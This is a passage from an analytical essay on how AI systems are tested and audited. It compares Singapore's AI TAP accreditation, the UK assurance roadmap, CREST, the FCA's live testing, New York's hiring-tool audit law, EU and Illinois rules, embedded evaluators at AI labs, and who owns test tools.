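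None of the criteria is about independence from the client, although financial health is relevant to it because a client can more easily put pressure on a firm that is short of money. Accreditation in the ISO/IEC sense also covers impartiality, while AI TAP's published criteria mostly cover competence. Gujarat's auditors were also qualified, but they weren't independent of their clients. A hospital that hires an accredited firm can be more confident that the firm knows how to test a summariser, but a patient who reads the report still doesn't know whether the firm would have told the hospital about unwelcome results.

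The accreditation is also narrow, covering only firms' testing of generative AI applications, so it is not evidence that PwC Singapore can test a bank's credit model for fairness. It is limited even within generative AI. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said the programme recognises firms for specific competencies and that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of system. A buyer should therefore ask for the firm's documented scope.

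The Foundation states plainly that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification" that a tested system is completely safe. Accreditation does not cover emergent risks, differences in how an organisation deploys the system, risks from connecting it to other companies' systems, or any change after the test. These exclusions cover a lot of what goes wrong in practice. Changi General Hospital's summariser, for example, depends on a model that its vendor can update after a test. The Foundation leaves the organisation that hires the tester responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

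An accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to apply for renewal. A short term makes sense because testers worked mainly on chatbots in 2025 and now have to deal with agents. People may still use a test report after the accreditation expires, so readers should check that the firm was accredited on the day of the test. The Foundation describes no spot checks on accredited firms' work during the year, and no procedure for clients or the public to complain about that work.

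The Foundation charges no fees, to keep the barrier low for capable firms. This also means it loses no income if it refuses an applicant. But it has other reasons to be lenient. It wants the testing industry to grow, and it offers to introduce accredited firms to customers. It also already knew most of the firms, since at least four of the five had tested applications in its pilot or its Sandbox. That experience is useful evidence of competence, but failing a partner can be awkward. Outsiders could better judge how demanding the programme is if the Foundation published how many applicants it had turned down.

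Buyers could easily confuse AI TAP with another Singaporean scheme. Since 17 February 2025, the Singapore Accreditation Council has had a programme for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). A hospital certified under that standard has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, but not that its summariser gets polyp sizes right.

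### Britain starts with people

The British government considered accrediting testing firms and decided it was too early. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways of improving the quality of outside testing: certifying or registering individual testers, certifying their procedures, and accrediting their firms.

It chose to start with individuals. Firms offer such different services that it would be hard to write general requirements for all of them, and there are few technical standards for an accredited firm to follow. Certifying a procedure could give the impression that experts agree on it when they don't. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes an average of six months to a year, and an AI application might have changed models twice in that time.

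The government is bringing together a consortium of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that AI assurance requires. Certification or registration of individuals could follow. The consortium will also work out what information testers need from their clients, who often refuse to share it or don't know what to share. There is a separate £11 million fund for new testing methods.

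The roadmap shows how unsettled the industry is. It puts the British AI assurance market at more than 524 companies in its foreword, but mentions an estimated 161 assurance firms in its introduction. The figures may use different definitions, but a buyer looking for a competent tester would want to know what those definitions are. Certificates in AI assurance already exist, but none are issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

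Registering individuals has one advantage over AI TAP's approach. A tester who could lose her registration for signing a false report has a reason to refuse a client's request for one, even if her employer wants to keep the client. That protection is years away, and a voluntary code won't provide it, but Singapore's deployers already have a list of firms they can call. AI TAP's accreditations are narrow and expire after a year, so the Foundation can correct early mistakes fairly easily, and starting early is a reasonable risk.

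### CREST and the price of a badge

Security testing of AI systems is further along because it can build on the older profession of penetration testing. CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, accredits penetration testing companies. In August 2026 it added an accreditation for testing the security of AI systems, according to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026).

CREST assesses a testing company's technical expertise, its individual testers, its methods and quality controls, and the evidence it uses to support its conclusions. The evidence matters most to outsiders, who need to know how a tester reached a finding as well as what it found. The tester must cover the whole system, including the documents it searches, its memory, its tools and any other software that its output affects, which suits AI agents well. But the accreditation covers only security, so an accredited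 company might show that nobody can steal patient records through a summariser and still miss errors in the summaries.

A company must already have CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Under CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures*, a new member with annual revenue under £1 million would pay £1,500 to apply for penetration testing, £500 for the AI supplement, £1,500 to join and at least £7,500 for a year's membership. The first-year total is at least £11,000 before tax, compared with nothing for AI TAP. An existing member with the penetration testing accreditation pays only the £500 supplement.

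For a large consultancy £11,000 is trivial, but it could keep out a start-up with two good testers. The fees also create a conflict of interest, because CREST earns income from the companies it judges. CREST keeps the application fee even if it rejects the applicant, which weakens the incentive to approve, but it may lose the membership fees that a rejected newcomer would have paid. Free accreditation avoids this conflict only as long as someone else funds it.

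### Testing under a regulator's eye

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has tried working alongside firms while they test. In AI Live Testing, a firm uses an AI system with real customers and discusses the plan and results with the FCA and its technical adviser, the testing company Advai. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* describes three phases. The firm first explains the system, its risks and its testing so far. The FCA then examines whether the firm's planned tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks. Finally, the firm runs the system in the live market, measures it against the agreed risks and metrics, and evaluates the findings with the FCA.

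The bank still runs the test itself, but the FCA sees the metrics before the live results exist, so the bank can't quietly swap them afterwards for ones that look better. This fixes one of the main weaknesses of self-run testing. The FCA may also ask for monitoring data, so it doesn't have to rely on the bank's summary.

Customers learn much less than the FCA does. The FCA protects firms' confidential information, and the terms provide for an evaluation of the whole programme rather than a report on each system. They also exclude auditing and technical certification. If a bank advertised its participation, customers could infer that the FCA had taken an interest in its system, but not that the FCA had approved it.

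Each group has roughly five to ten firms, which the FCA picks partly for being ready to launch. The second group began in April 2026, and its eight firms include Barclays, Lloyds Banking Group, UBS and the credit-data company Experian, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme* (2026). Their uses of AI include credit scoring and payments by AI agents. The FCA's findings will therefore describe well-prepared volunteers. The FCA had planned to publish its evaluation towards the end of 2026, but Digital Watch reports that the full evaluation of the second group is due in 2027.

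Finadium's *Firms think UK FCA's AI Live Testing could help overcome "PoC paralysis"* reports that firms responding to the FCA's proposal wanted the programme kept separate from ordinary supervision. A bank will be more candid about a credit model's mistakes if the people it tells can't fine it. But a regulator that learns of serious harm to customers can hardly ignore it just because the bank disclosed it through the programme. The compromise suggested earlier, protecting companies that fix the problems they find, would make sense here too.

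### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City went further with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnicity, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, here called the impact ratio.

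The law has produced few audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months. *Null Compliance* (2024), as summarised in *Applied and Filtered* (2026), found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight could conclude that it needs no audit. A job applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one the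 law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law. Dye's argument about silent companies describes a similar problem.

*Applied and Filtered* reports that 96% of the audits employers posted had impact ratios above 0.80, the four-fifths threshold. That figure can't be quite right as stated. If 5% of 391 employers posted one audit each, there were between 18 and 21 audits, and no whole number of passing audits would round to 96%. The figure probably counts individual ratios. Whichever it counts, employers with bad ratios had good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply to them, so the good results don't show that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair.

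Even a complete set of audits could miss a lot. *Applied and Filtered* examined Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency in Spain. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. If everyone else was a man, that gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, and an auditor who looked only at these totals would find nothing wrong. But the ratio for shortlisting, an earlier step, was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time ones. The researchers conclude that New York's law fails to detect the bias it was meant to prevent. Data from one Spanish agency can't establish that, but they do show that overall hiring totals can hide disparities at earlier steps and in particular kinds of job.

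The law also leaves a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The rules also allow an audit to omit data from certain periods if the employer discloses this. City officials who read the audit can't easily fill these gaps because, as *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out, regulators work from the report and never see the code behind it. That paper proposes nine items that every fairness audit should report. In each of its examples, the published rate supported one conclusion and another number the auditor had already calculated supported the opposite, so reporting both would take very little extra work.

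The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. In a December 2025 audit, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while DiNapoli's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of the 17 may be trivial or not violations at all, but a gap this large suggests that the department had barely looked. According to DLA Piper, the department used neither its enforcement workbook nor its access to the city's technology office.

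The department otherwise relied on complaints. DiNapoli's auditors called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, and staff misdirected 75% of the calls. Few applicants would call anyway. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, applicants often don't know an AI tool has screened them, and the department struggled to spot violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. Complaints were therefore least likely against employers that hid their use of AI, which were also the ones most likely to break the law.

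The fines look large on paper. At up to $1,500 per violation per day, a single violation could cost $547,500 over a year. An employer that thinks nobody will check can ignore that. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, and the department has agreed to most of DiNapoli's recommendations. (DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on this law, so it benefits if they worry.)

The simplest improvement would be to make every employer above a certain size declare whether it uses a hiring tool and, if so, why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. Failing to declare would then be a violation, and an employer that lied would have made a false statement to the city. New York has a related problem with its own agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that another of DiNapoli's audits raised concerns about the city's reliance on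 agencies to report which AI systems they use.

### Europe and Illinois

For most uses that the European Union's AI Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it meets the Act's requirements. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's duties for high-risk systems as predominantly self-regulatory. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already need outside approval.

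A European declaration of conformity for a hiring tool is therefore normally a first-party statement. It still has some value, because the provider must keep documents that an authority can ask for, and a false declaration is easier to punish than a vague advertisement. The EU is stricter with online platforms, and its Digital Services Act requires those with more than 45 million users in the EU to have an independent audit every year.

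*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's new law as the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028. A hospital that uses one of these companies' models in its summariser may eventually learn more about its vendor, but it will still have to test the summariser itself because the law doesn't cover deployers.

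### Assessors inside AI companies

Two vendors have given outsiders more access than any of these laws require. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

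These terms are much better for readers than a normal consultancy contract, which lets the client withhold an unwelcome report. But the companies still chose their assessors and negotiated what the assessors could see. A redaction does little damage if the report marks and explains it. Delay can be worse, because the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads about its faults.

Few deployers could attract six resident assessors, or would need them. But a hospital could copy the publication terms. Its contract with a testing firm could let the firm publish its findings, with redactions only for patient data and unfixed security flaws.

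### The argument over self-assessment

People who favour self-assessment usually argue first that an organisation knows its own work. A hospital knows that its doctors write "TA" for a kind of polyp and that Tuesday's reports come from a different laboratory, while an outside tester has to find this out. But an organisation that knows its work may still not know how to test AI. Kim and colleagues point out that many organisations lack the capacity or resources to design their own assessments. A small clinic may know its patients very well and have no idea how many test cases it needs.

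Speed and cost are better arguments for self-run testing. An engineer can rerun 200 reports after every change to the system prompt, and nobody would want to wait for an outside firm each time. This is a good reason for deployers to test constantly, but a weaker one for never letting anyone else check the version they put into use.

Confidentiality is a weaker argument, given the protections described earlier. Business groups raised it with NTIA, which still recommended in 2024 that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed.

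The shortage of testers is real, and both the British government and the AI Verify Foundation complain of it. The 2025 pilot gives a rough idea of its size. If an outside test takes 100 hours, half of them the tester's, someone who works 1,600 hours a year could do 32 tests, and five firms with ten testers each could do 1,600. That might well cover the systems that decide who gets a loan, a job or a biopsy, though not every company chatbot in Singapore. The estimate leaves out the time it takes to train testers and build their tools, but it still suggests that scarcity is a much stronger argument for choosing carefully which systems get an outside test than for exempting all of them.

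The obvious objection to self-assessment is that deployers have a conflict of interest. They can also be wrong in good faith, because a team that has spent a year on a chatbot tends to test what it thought of while building it.

Results from self-run tests are also hard to compare, as they are when each deployer sets its own pass mark. Outside testers don't necessarily solve this, since two firms can use different methods too. Shared methods would help more, whoever runs the test. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

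Kim and colleagues built a prototype of a shared method. It includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for engineers, managers, users and the people the system affects, a rubric for grading both the process and its results, and a template for the final report. In an interview, a nurse might tell the assessor that nobody on the night shift reads the summariser's warnings, which no benchmark would reveal.

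They tried the method on two systems: a tool that labels business documents at a large private company, and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system, and that assessors need flexibility and have to get involved at the right time.

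This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers applied their own method, so this was also a self-run test, and the experts gave opinions on the method without having used it on the two systems. Nobody has shown that an outside assessor with these materials finds more faults than an internal team would with the same materials. Kim and colleagues say the framework also suits qualified insiders, so someone could give both teams the same system and compare the faults they report. That comparison would be more useful to this debate than another set of principles.

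### Who owns the test tools

An independent tester may still depend on a tool owned by a company with an interest in the result. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes software that developers use to test and attack their own AI applications. A company could then use OpenAI's tool to decide whether to build its chatbot on a model from OpenAI or a competitor.

Whoever maintains a test tool decides which attacks it includes, which grader it uses by default and how soon it covers a newly discovered weakness. Small choices like these can unintentionally favour one vendor's models, so the difficulty exists even if OpenAI rigs nothing. If customers run their tests on the owner's servers, the owner may also learn where its competitors' models fail.

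Promptfoo's core software is open source, which reduces the danger. Anyone can read the code, change the grader or keep using an old version. Few deployers will read the code, but competitors' engineers have a strong incentive to check it for bias. Open source gives less protection if the best attacks are in a paid service that outsiders can't inspect.

Singapore's tools belong to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, which seems a better owner for this purpose. But Google, IBM and Microsoft joined the foundation when it began in 2023, and some of Moonshot's tests use graders from OpenAI and Meta. A deployer choosing between vendors can protect itself fairly easily by running the same prompts through two tools with different owners. If the tools rank the vendors differently, someone should read the models' answers.
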